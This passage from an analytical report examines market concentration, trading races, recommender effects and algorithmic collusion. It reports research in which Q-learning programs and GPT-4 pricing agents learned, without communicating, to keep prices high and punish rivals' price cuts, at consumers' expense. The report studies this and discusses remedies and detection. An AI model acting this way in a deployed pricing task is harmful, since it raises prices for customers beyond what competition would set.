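Six firms, which the study does not name, won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses. The top three had 55% of the wins and 66% of the losses. The leaders had a larger share of losses than of wins, so they led because they entered so many races, not because they won an unusually high proportion of them. The published shares put the HHI for race wins between roughly 0.13 and 0.19, an effective number of five to eight firms. Luck cannot explain this concentration, because the 100 largest stocks had about 2.3 million races in the period, and over that many, equally fast firms that entered equally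 often would have had almost identical shares.

Under the rule that the first message takes everything, a trader who is a microsecond faster wins the whole trade, much as AI customers in the Magentic experiment rewarded the fastest seller. Budish and others have proposed replacing this rule with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then fills them together at one price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes research on Taiwan's stock exchange, which made the opposite change in 2020, from batch auctions to continuous trading. Trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, but faster traders benefited disproportionately, and private investors who traded smaller stocks had bigger losses. The switch moved money towards the fast firms, but reversing it would give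 up the easier trading and more accurate prices.

### Who takes from whom

A firm's share of race wins does not show whether it keeps the market supplied with offers or mostly takes other people's. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's *Addendum to Occasional Paper 50* (2020), published by the British regulator, divides all trading in races by who posted the offer and who accepted it, and groups the six leading firms by behaviour. Four of them took five times as much as they provided, while the other two provided somewhat more than they took.

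| Who accepted the offer | Posted by the four takers | Posted by the two balanced firms | Posted by everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four takers | 5.7% | 17.2% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Two balanced firms | 2.5% | 6.4% | 13.3% | 22.2% |
| Everyone else | 3.2% | 7.4% | 10.1% | 20.7% |
| Total | 11.4% | 31.0% | 57.7% | 100% |

The largest single flow, about a third of the volume, went from firms outside the top six to the four takers. These slower firms tried to cancel in about 8% of the races that involved their offers, compared with 35% for the top six. But once someone had accepted a stale offer, the top six lost almost as much as the slower firms, on average 0.017% of the trade's value compared with 0.019%.

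The top six firms took 79% of the volume traded in races but had posted only 42% of it. The first figure is more relevant to who profits from speed, while the second, much lower figure is more relevant to what would happen if these firms stopped trading.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead

Nine weeks of messages cannot show whether the same six firms would still lead a year later. Aquilina and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Baron and co-authors, who found in Swedish data that relatively faster firms earned significantly more. Those profits could pay for the next microwave link or specialised chip and so keep a firm ahead. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same firms through several rounds of new technology and count how often the ranking changed.

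Revenue figures, at least, are available for the same named firms from one year to the next. The 2025 figures below come from Sen (2026), reporting for Reuters, and the 2024 figures come from Global Trading's *Jane Street took 10% of US equity market in 2024*. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) confirms the growth at Citadel Securities.

| Trading revenue, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
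|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 20.5 | 39.6 |
| Hudson River Trading | no figure | 12.3 |
| Citadel Securities | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| JPMorgan Chase (a bank) | no figure | 35.8 |

Jane Street earned 2.1 times as much as Citadel Securities in 2024 and 3.2 times as much in 2025. One year's growth in this gap is weak evidence of a lasting lead.

Dividing Jane Street's revenue by the total for all non-bank trading firms would not give a reliable market share. According to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge as Jane Street and Citadel Securities drive record* (2026), the analysts Crisil Coalition Greenwich put that total at $114 billion in 2025. Hedgeweek does not list the firms included, and $84.3 billion of the total comes from trading and investing with the firms' own money, not from making markets for others. Jane Street's income comes from a different mix of sources, and its holdings in private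 companies, including Anthropic, also raised its profits.

Trading volume allows a fairer comparison because the numerator and denominator count the same trades. Jane Street, the firm with the highest revenue, handled more than 10% of North American share trading in 2024 and 16% of ordinary trading in American exchange-traded funds, which trade like stocks. A 10% share adds only 0.01 to an HHI, so the firm was far from dominating share trading by volume.

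### Fewer market-makers

A market-maker continually offers to buy and sell, and earns the difference between its two prices. In several markets the number of such firms has fallen. EBS, a currency-trading platform, had about 90 non-bank market-makers in 2016, and according to *Bank vs non-bank* (2026), that number has since fallen by more than half. Most of the decline was among the smallest firms. The number of non-banks trading up to $250 million fell by around 70%, while the share trading more than $2 billion held steady. Minutes from the ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank, describe non-bank currency trading as increasingly concentrated in a few large firms.

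A falling count of firms can make concentration look worse than it is. Suppose ten large firms split 95% of a market equally and eighty small ones split the rest. If fifty of the small firms leave, the count drops from 90 to 40, but the effective number of firms falls only from 11.1 to 10.4. The currency platforms have not published the market shares that would show whether their markets resemble this example.

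Trading among non-banks can also become more concentrated in a few firms without non-banks as a group gaining market share from banks. On LSEG Matching, a rival platform, non-banks made up 20% of the firms posting offers in January 2022 and 33% in June 2026. But in *The Last Look…*, a column on currency markets, Lambert (2026) interprets the same platforms' data as evidence that non-banks' influence has stabilised or perhaps shrunk a little.

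Banks and non-banks also supply different kinds of offers. Jones and Houston (2026) presented figures to the central bank's advisory group showing that a typical bank's order on EBS stayed open for 290 seconds and a typical non-bank's for about 3. When Japan intervened to support the yen on April 30, 2026, non-banks constantly moved their offers to follow the price, while banks already had bids waiting far below it. A platform could therefore lose a large non-bank and keep many of its standing offers, though its prices might adjust more slowly.

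American options markets had a similar decline. Options are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. For *Roundtable on Options Market Structure* (2026), staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, counted the brokers that reported income from making markets in options. The number fell every year from 2015 to 2021 and has been stable since. Most of the firms that dropped out of the count had little capital, and the staff note that some may have merged instead of closing. Meanwhile, trading spread across more exchanges, and by 2025 none had more than a fifth of it, though fewer companies owned those exchanges. The same market can therefore look more or less concentrated depending on whether one counts exchanges, their owners or market-makers.

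### Four ordinary explanations

Hedgeweek attributes the trading firms' rise partly to rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, which limited the risks that banks could take with their own money. The rules could plausibly explain why business left banks, but not why a few trading firms picked up so much of it, or why non-bank revenue jumped 45% in 2025, long after the rules were adopted. None of these reports tests the explanation, for example by comparing products the rules restricted with products they didn't restrict.

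Fixed costs are a better explanation for the loss of small firms. The American options price feed carried about 9 billion messages a day in January 2017 and 131 billion by December 2025. The number of different contracts traded in a year grew eightfold between 2012 and 2025. A market-maker has to process the feed and price the contracts however little it trades, so the cost per trade is highest for the smallest firms. Platforms can also set minimum trading requirements. To get the fastest EBS data feed, a firm must trade at least $200 million a day and act as market-maker for at least 40% of its weekly volume.

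In options markets, large trading firms pay retail brokers for the right to handle their customers' orders. SEC staff cite research from 2022 in which the top three firms accounted for as much as 90% of these payments. Some exchanges then guarantee a market-maker with ties to the firm that bought the order a share of it, such as 40%, if the market-maker matches the best price. A small rival could therefore offer an equally good price and still get less of the business.

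Market volatility is the simplest explanation for the record revenues of 2025, because investors trade more when prices swing. Banks' trading revenue also rose, but only by 13%, and gains on private investments probably explain part of the difference. Crisil says it is unclear whether the high revenues will last. Volatility in 2025 cannot explain why small firms were leaving years earlier.

Fixed costs therefore seem to best explain why the number of firms fell, with payments for retail orders adding to concentration in options. Recent AI is probably not the cause, since the decline in options ended in 2021, before businesses began to use language models widely. Older forms of automation are harder to rule out, because programs that revise their prices thousands of times a minute produce much of the message traffic that small firms cannot afford to process.

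### Portfolios that grow alike

Market shares do not show whether separate firms are making the same choices. A thousand funds could each hold a thousandth of the market and still all sell the same stock on the same day. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for such convergence in the holdings that large American investment managers must report every quarter. Their full dataset has 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024. Their main test stops in 2022 and uses only managers with at least $500 million, about 1,600 to 3,000 per quarter.

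They measured how alike two portfolios are with cosine similarity. If one manager puts a fraction *uᵢ* of its money in stock *i* and another puts in *vᵢ*, then

similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / √[(u₁² + u₂² + …)(v₁² + v₂² + …)]

This measure of portfolio similarity is 0 when two managers have no stock in common and 1 when they hold the same stocks in the same proportions. The average over pairs of managers rose from 0.089 before the last quarter of 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. Meng and Chen chose 2016 as the dividing line because asset managers began to use deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, around then.

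Portfolios can become more alike without anyone trading. Suppose two managers each hold ten stocks in equal amounts and have only one in common. Their portfolios' similarity is 0.10. If the price of the shared stock rises by 6.5% and the other prices do not change, the similarity rises to 0.112, a 12% increase, as large as the one Meng and Chen found. If the shared stock doubles in price, the similarity triples to 0.31. The largest American technology companies grew much faster than most others in these years, and many managers held them. The average portfolio's HHI also rose, from 0.066 to 0.076, as one would expect when a few widely held stocks outgrow the rest. Index funds, which copy the market, would add to the effect.

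Meng and Chen separated the effect of AI from such causes with an instrumental variable, something that makes some managers more likely to adopt AI but affects their portfolios in no other way. Any portfolio differences that follow from it must then come from AI. Their instrument multiplies the fraction of a manager's 2013–2015 portfolio in the fifty most widely held stocks by how similar all the other managers' portfolios have become. They treat the first number as a sign of openness to technology.

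This instrument probably fails the second requirement. A manager who already owned the fifty most popular stocks would come to resemble other managers as those stocks rose, with or without AI. The instrument is also calculated partly from other managers' similarity, which is the convergence it should help to explain. A second version replaces that similarity with the data-centre revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia and gives a compatible result. But it still uses the fraction held in popular stocks, so both versions could be wrong in the same way.

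The measure of AI use is weak as well. Meng and Chen counted company filings that mention "artificial intelligence", but companies can mention AI without using it to pick stocks. The count grew from 196 in 2013 to at least 10,000 a year from 2021. Its correlation with portfolio similarity is 0.55, which they report as significant at the 1% level. With only ten or twelve yearly observations, however, a correlation of that size would ordinarily have a p-value of 0.06 to 0.10. Any two quantities that both rose over the decade would also be correlated.

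Some of Meng and Chen's checks do support an AI effect. The result did not hold when mentions of blockchain or cloud computing replaced mentions of AI, and managers' early holdings of popular stocks did not predict convergence before 2016. Between calm and stressful periods, differences in returns grew by 41% among other managers but by 8% among those classed as AI users, as one would expect if AI users relied on similar signals. Meng and Chen call the evidence suggestive. The paper's figures for minute-by-minute behaviour in crashes come from its model, not from market records.

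A clearer test would follow managers who lost or gained access to a particular model on a known date. Meng and Chen cite research by Bertomeu and colleagues that used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in this way. If managers who depended on the model became less alike during a ban while similar managers abroad did not, rising share prices could not explain the difference.

### Traders that learn to hold back

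Separate traders can also raise their joint profits without any of them gaining an advantage over the others. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) showed this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using simulations in which two learning programs trade against other investors. In each period, only the programs have access to an asset's true value. The more of an underpriced asset they buy, the closer its price rises to that value and the less they earn on each unit.

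A simplified version shows why this rewards restraint. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than its usual price, and each unit the programs order raises the price by 1.

| What the two programs order | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete: 0.333 each | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Both hold back: 0.25 each | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| First orders 0.375, second orders 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.094 |

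Each does best by ordering more while the other holds back. If both reason that way, they end up in the first row. A cartel would agree on the second row and earn 12.5% more. In the simulations with little random trading, the programs got about three quarters of the way from the first row to the second, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

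The programs use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table that estimates how profitable every possible order would be in every situation. After each period it revises one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

At first the programs order at random, and over time they increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. The situation includes the asset's current value, its last value and its last price. A program can therefore react to how far the price moved last time, which depends on how much the other program ordered.

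The two trading programs learned to punish large price deviations. When Dou and colleagues secretly pushed the price slightly off course, the programs did not react. After a larger push, both traded aggressively in the next period and more mildly in the one after, then resumed holding back. The same thing happened when the researchers forced one program to order too much. Removing the last price from the programs' inputs reduced the extra profit to zero. This is strong causal evidence about the simulation, because the researchers changed one thing and the collusion disappeared.

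With a lot of random trading in the market, the programs still earned extra profits, but for a different reason. A large order sometimes lost heavily by chance. The program then lowered its estimate of that order's value and stopped trying it, so it never learned that the loss was a fluke. When an order did well by chance, the program tried it again, and the estimate came down to the right level. Over time both programs became too cautious, which raised profits for both. When the researchers forced one to order more, the other didn't react. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity.

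In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling either mechanism collusion, asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" His objection is reasonable, especially for the second mechanism, but other investors lose the same money whatever it is called. In the low-noise simulations, each program earned about 54 per period on the study's scale, and investors who ignored news lost about 108.

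A more serious doubt is whether real traders could learn this. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At a thousand periods a second, that would take between six hours and nineteen months, and each program would try every order at random more than a million times in that time. No firm would pay for that with real money. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train trading programs in simulated markets first. That avoids the cost, but programs that two rivals train separately would never have traded against each other. It is an open question whether they would still settle into restraint once they did.

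Newer methods may need less training. The 2024 paper *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* describes work by Cont and Xiong in which market-makers trained by deep learning settled on wider gaps between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports that some modern methods reach above-competitive prices much faster than Q-learning, though that evidence comes from programs that set product prices, not from traders.

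The HHI over the two programs is 0.5 whether they compete or hold back, so a regulator watching only market shares would see no change. With order logs, the regulator could look for the punishment by checking whether the same few firms trade more aggressively just after an accidental price jump. This check would detect the first mechanism but miss the second, which involves no retaliation. The number of firms is still worth watching, because the extra profits generally shrank as Dou and colleagues added programs. A market that loses many of its traders may make it easier for the rest to learn to hold back.

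### Automated does not mean AI

By the time of the London races in 2015, firms had already moved some of their trading programs from software to specialised hardware to save time. A program that must respond within millionths of a second most likely follows fixed rules that people wrote beforehand. Large language models are far too slow to respond in that time. The races are therefore good evidence of how automation and market rules affect firm concentration, but not of how AI systems that learn or reason would behave in the same market.

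An exchange log also records which firm sent an order, but not whether the decision came from a fixed rule, a learning program or a person using an AI assistant. The log therefore cannot show how much trading firms have delegated to AI, and neither can their accounts. Jane Street's 2025 revenue was about $11 million for each of its 3,500 employees, but a volatile year would raise that figure even if people made the same decisions as before.

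Shared-model concentration is the hardest of the three quantities to observe here. Six firms might use six independently built systems, or they might all buy forecasts from one AI developer. Regulators could require an identifier for the algorithm behind each order, but two firms sharing a model would still look independent unless the identifier also named the underlying model.

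## Online platforms: rankings that entrench leads and prices that rise together

A stock exchange ranks offers by price and arrival time, but an online shop or a music service can rank its products however it likes, and it often puts the most popular ones first. A small early lead can then grow by itself, as under preferential attachment, and the growth shows in market shares. Many sellers also let software set their prices. If the programs of several rivals learn to keep prices high, all the sellers gain at their customers' expense, but this power doesn't show in market shares because each seller's share stays the same.

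### One music chart, run eight times

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called MusicLab to find out how much of a hit's success comes from other people's choices. The 14,341 participants, who came mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some of them, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight copies of the market, which they called worlds. Every count began at zero, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world.

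The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the site showed the songs in a grid and shuffled them for every visitor, so a popular song had a high download count but no better position. The second time, the site listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Visitors who could not see the download counts also saw the songs in a column, but in random order.

Visible counts made success more unequal. In both experiments, the Gini coefficient of the songs' download shares was higher in all eight worlds with counts than in the market without them. It was higher still when the site also sorted the songs by popularity.

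Success became harder to predict as well. If mᵢⱼ is song *i*'s share of the downloads in world *j*, the song's unpredictability is

uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds *j* and *k*

Two worlds would differ a little even if visitors didn't influence one another, because they contain different people. To measure this difference, the researchers randomly split the visitors who saw no counts into two groups, compared them, and repeated this a thousand times. The worlds with visible counts differed from one another by more than these groups did, especially when the site sorted the songs. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but the others could finish almost anywhere.

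The second experiment changed the layout as well as the order, and people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so some of the extra inequality may come from position rather than from trust in other people's taste. The cause makes little difference to a seller.

The eight copies matter because no one can tell from a single market how much of a song's success was luck. A song with 8% of the downloads in one market may be one of the best of the 48, or an ordinary song that a few early visitors happened to like. If it gets between 7 and 9% in each of the other seven markets too, listeners evidently want it. If it gets between 1 and 3% in those markets, the 8% was mostly luck. The market without counts gives a separate estimate of the song's appeal, because early luck cannot build up there.

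Salganik and colleagues point out that all this is hard to see in hindsight. When people can see one another's choices, they seem to agree about what is good, and the winner's success looks predictable afterwards. Similarly, when most of a market has chosen the same supplier or AI model, the customers' agreement is weak evidence that it is better if they could see what earlier customers had picked.

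A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false counts by inverting the popularity ranking and showing it to 12,207 new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered. Whoever controls the displayed ranking can therefore choose many of the winners, but not all.

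A platform could test itself in the same way by dividing its customers into groups and keeping separate popularity counts for each. An ordinary A/B test would not work because all the groups contribute to one set of counts, so luck in one group would affect the others.

### Wider choices for each customer, narrower sales overall

Everyone in a MusicLab world saw the same download counts, whereas recommender systems show different products to different customers. This could lead people to products that no bestseller list would include, but the field evidence is mixed.

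*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) analyses a randomised experiment on the website of a large North American retailer. Some customers saw recommendations based on what buyers of the same product had also bought or viewed, and others saw none. The recommendations made sales more concentrated across a wide range of product categories. Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but they lost market share because popular products gained more. Individual customers did not necessarily buy a narrower range of products, and some bought a wider one.

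Each customer's purchases can become more varied while total sales become less so. Suppose four customers each buy a different book. The HHI over books is 0.25, and the effective number of books is four. A recommender then persuades all four customers to buy the same fifth book. Each customer now has two books instead of one, but the fifth book accounts for half of all sales. The HHI rises to 0.31, and the effective number of books falls to 3.2.

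By contrast, Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011), in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail*, found that a retailer's sales were less concentrated on its website than in its catalogue, though both offered the same products at the same prices. Customers who used the website's search and recommendation tools also bought more of the niche products. This is weaker evidence of cause, since people with unusual tastes may be more likely to search.

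The two results are compatible. Search helps customers find obscure products they would miss in a catalogue, so moving a shop online may spread its sales across more products. Adding recommendations based on past purchases may then partly reverse this.

### Programs that learn to punish a price cut

When a market has only a few sellers, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, and this temptation normally keeps prices down. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied what happens when programs set the prices. They used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method of the simulated traders that learned to hold back. Each unit costs a seller 1 to make. Out of every 100 potential customers, the number who buy from seller *i* is

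qᵢ = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sellers' prices and the final 1 represents people who buy from neither. If both sellers think only about the current period, each charges 1.47. A cartel would charge 1.92.

The programs learned to earn 70 to 90% of the extra profit a cartel would make, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. The average in the main simulations was 85%. The middle column below shows what that means if both charge the same price.

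| | Competition | The programs | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | about 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Markup over cost | 47% | 77% | 92% |
| Units each seller sells | 47 | 42 | 36 |
| Each seller's profit | 22.3 | 32.0 | 33.7 |
| Each seller's share of sales | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| HHI over sellers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As with the simulated traders, the HHI is the same whether the sellers compete or not, though the markup nearly doubles from the first column to the last. (In practice the two programs settled on exactly the same constant price in only about a quarter of the simulations. In the rest, their prices differed or moved in cycles, so their shares would not always have been exactly equal.)

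At the middle price of 1.77, a seller can still raise its profit for one period from about 32 to 35 by cutting its price to 1.60. But if the other seller notices and both drop to the competitive price, each earns nearly 10 less for every period that this lasts, which outweighs the gain from the cut.

The programs could learn this because they remembered the last period's prices. Each chose among 15 prices for each of the 15 × 15 combinations of previous prices, so its table held 3,375 estimates. A program could therefore learn one response to a rival's high price and another to a rival's cut. After a cut, the programs charged low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high ones, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate.

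High prices alone would not prove any of this, as Calvano and colleagues stress, because a badly designed program might fail to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. They therefore tested what happened when punishment was impossible or pointless. Programs without a memory earned only modest extra profits. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight, the profit gain fell from more than 80% to 16%. In about half of the main simulations, each program's strategy was also the best possible response to the other's, and the profit lost by not playing a best response averaged just 0.2%. More competitors weakened the effect, but it remained substantial with three or four.

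People can also learn to keep prices high, so it is useful to compare pricing programs with human sellers. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put both in the same experimental markets. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as programs replaced people. With three, programs weakened competition only when most of the firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

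### German petrol stations, with one program or two

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authorities as it happens. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses these reports for every station from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it.

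The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from changes in their behaviour. For each station, they found the week in which each of three measures shifted most sharply: the number of price changes per day, the average size of a price change, and the time the station took to respond to a rival. Because a station might change one of these habits for many reasons, they counted it as an adopter only if at least two of the three shifted within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the middle of 2017, when the software was being introduced.

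A station that buys new software may also have a better manager or a changing neighbourhood, either of which could raise its margin, the gap between the retail and wholesale price. To separate the software's effect from these other causes, Assad and colleagues used the fraction of a brand's stations that had adopted it as an instrumental variable. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software for its stations, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station.

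| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Adopting station with no competitor in its postcode | None detected |
| Two stations, one adopts | None detected |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software raised margins elsewhere by weakening competition rather than by predicting demand better. The timing is also consistent with this. In markets with two stations, margins began to rise about a year after both had adopted the software, perhaps because the programs needed time to learn. Around then, these stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

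The estimates changed between versions. An early draft by Assad put the increase for two adopters at 28%. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the final version, which used four signs of adoption instead of three and counted only about 20% of stations as adopters. That version found that margins rose by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations when all of them adopted. Every version found an increase where all stations adopt, but its exact size is less certain. The instrument is also open to question, since a brand that pays for new software might change its pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

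Market shares may not have changed at these stations either, so investigators also have to measure markups. This is unusually easy for petrol because wholesale prices are public. For most products, investigators have to estimate the cost of making one more unit, which firms seldom publish. A rising markup can also reflect falling costs or better service. It helps to compare markets where one station installed the software with markets where both did, because falling costs at a station that installs it would raise that station's margin whether or not its rival installs it too.

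The study also cannot show whether two separate programs learned to compete less or one vendor's program was running at both stations. In the second case, shared-model concentration has risen along with margins. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out. The vendors say that a large majority of their customers let the software set prices without human intervention, so under either explanation much of the pricing is now automated.

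### Language models and the fear of a price war

Unlike a Q-learning program, which starts with no information about markets, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran two GPT-4 agents for only 300 periods in the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself between periods. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperating or retaliating. Neither agent was told that its competitor was a computer.

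Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions tested, but a few words made a large difference. In 21 markets, agents reminded not to take actions that undermine profitability earned total profits close to those of a cartel, and prices sometimes went even higher than a cartel would set them. Prices in those markets were substantially lower when the instructions instead mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Agents given the first version also said, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so the second version did not supply a missing fact.

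Some agents wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It set substantially higher prices than it had the first time. This is good evidence that the notes influenced the agent's choices. The same test is impossible with human managers because nobody can edit their memories, but they may reason similarly. Fish and colleagues cite a survey by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with low skills favoured undercutting.

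The effect persisted with the newer GPT-5.2, but not every model shows it as strongly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the cartel price. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive level. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), by Neves and Bussmann of Brazil's competition authority, found prices above the competitive level with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3. The results depended partly on whether the agents worked in English or Portuguese.

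Garra also tested remedies. Changing the agents' incentives or competitors lowered prices more than warning them did. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, with larger deductions for larger overcharges, brought prices close to that level. Adding an active third seller that behaved at random worked best.

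Use of such software appears to be spreading outside the laboratory. Fish and colleagues cite Adams and co-authors (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. A search for joint market power needs this kind of data, but the data alone don't show that the firms stopped competing. Better predictions of what customers will pay could also raise an adopter's markup.

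### Is the collusion slow, fragile or a mistake?

Calvano's pricing programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle at typical settings. German petrol prices change about once an hour, so that many periods would take 97 years, but margins in that market rose after about one year.

Newer algorithms can reach high prices faster than Q-learning, which after each observation revises its estimate for only one exact combination of prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic, which also revises its estimates for similar prices. These programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly changes. In 36% of the simulated cases, punishments made a price cut unprofitable, and in the others the gain from cutting was typically only hundredths of a percent. Six years is still too long to explain the German result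 if the programs there started untrained, but according to Clark and Ershov, commercial software first trains on historical data. Language models need no training in the market, and the 300 periods of the GPT-4 experiment would take less than two weeks at one price an hour.

Learned collusion may also break down when conditions change. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which programs that had learned to collude returned to competitive prices when they met unfamiliar opponents. This is a serious problem for the idea that programs could learn to collude in private training and keep colluding once firms release them into the market. It is less of a problem for agents that can adapt to new opponents. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the two sellers used different kinds of pricing agent.

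Other critics think that much of the simulated collusion is a mistake that a better program would avoid. A program that stops experimenting too soon may never discover that a lower price would earn more. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) explains that two identical programs can experiment in step, so neither learns what it would earn by cutting its price alone. Hadfield and Koh describe research by Abada and Lambin in which forcing programs to explore more pushed prices towards the competitive level. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, although most of the experiments rely on it.

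*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes earlier work arguing that high prices harm customers however a program came to charge them. They do, but the cause affects how long the prices last. A competitor with better software can profit by undercutting a program that charges a high price by mistake, but gains nothing by undercutting one that will retaliate. Mistakes can still persist if all the sellers stop looking for improvements. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a lower bound on the probability that they will.

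High prices may arise without threats or mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* analyses a market in which one seller commits to a learning program that does about as well over time as the best single price it could have chosen. The other seller then works out how best to price against that program. Prices end up close to a monopolist's, although neither seller punishes the other and both pursue their own revenue sensibly. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss this.

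The objections considerably weaken the case that today's pricing software works like Calvano's programs. They weaken the German finding less, because it is based on prices that drivers actually paid. The mechanism behind that finding remains uncertain, since the researchers never saw the software.

### A platform and its sellers against the same shopper

Rankings and pricing interact when an AI agent does the shopping. The experiments with AI buyers showed that these agents have predictable weaknesses, such as a preference for certain positions on the page. The platform controls the positions, and the sellers write the descriptions. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) examines what happens when the platform and the sellers learn to exploit the same agent without any contact with each other.

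Affonso's simulated market has one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent, which is a formula rather than a language model. The agent scores each product on quality and price and adds points for a prominent position, a badge and persuasive wording. Affonso set the size of these biases to match experiments with real models. The platform uses Q-learning to decide how much sellers' payments should count in the ranking. Each seller learns how much effort to put into its product descriptions and how much to pay for prominence.

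Consumers' benefit is the quality of what the agent buys minus its price. Compared with a market where the platform ranks by quality and sellers don't manipulate their descriptions, this benefit fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than double the 17.4% fall you would get by adding the two separate effects.

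The sellers' contribution changes sign when they can buy the top positions. Better products earn higher margins in this model, so their sellers can spend more on persuasive descriptions. If the ranking follows quality, persuasion mostly leads the agent to good products. If sellers can buy the top positions, poor products can reach them too, and persuasive wording is most effective there. The lowest-quality seller's share of wins rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

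Sales can therefore look more evenly spread while consumers do worse. Seller concentration, measured by HHI, might even fall as the platform gains power by selling prominence. Detecting the change would require comparing the quality and price of what agents buy with what was available, and recording how much sellers pay for prominence.

The size of the harm depends on assumptions that enlarge it. The agent must always buy something, so the platform never loses a dissatisfied customer. The agent's biases never change, although developers update their models and could correct them. Position bias alone accounts for a 29.4% loss, and the effect disappears without the biases. The sellers' learning helped consumers when payments had a weight of up to 0.67 and did great harm at a weight of 1. Affonso therefore describes the ranking rule as a switch, but the study tested no weights in between, so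 the change could be gradual.

### What the law reaches

Competition law treats rivals who agree to raise prices differently from rivals who separately decide to keep them high. Authorities look for communication between competitors, and Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions. This approach misses programs that learn from each other's prices not to undercut one another, as well as Affonso's platform and sellers, who neither coordinate nor compete with each other.

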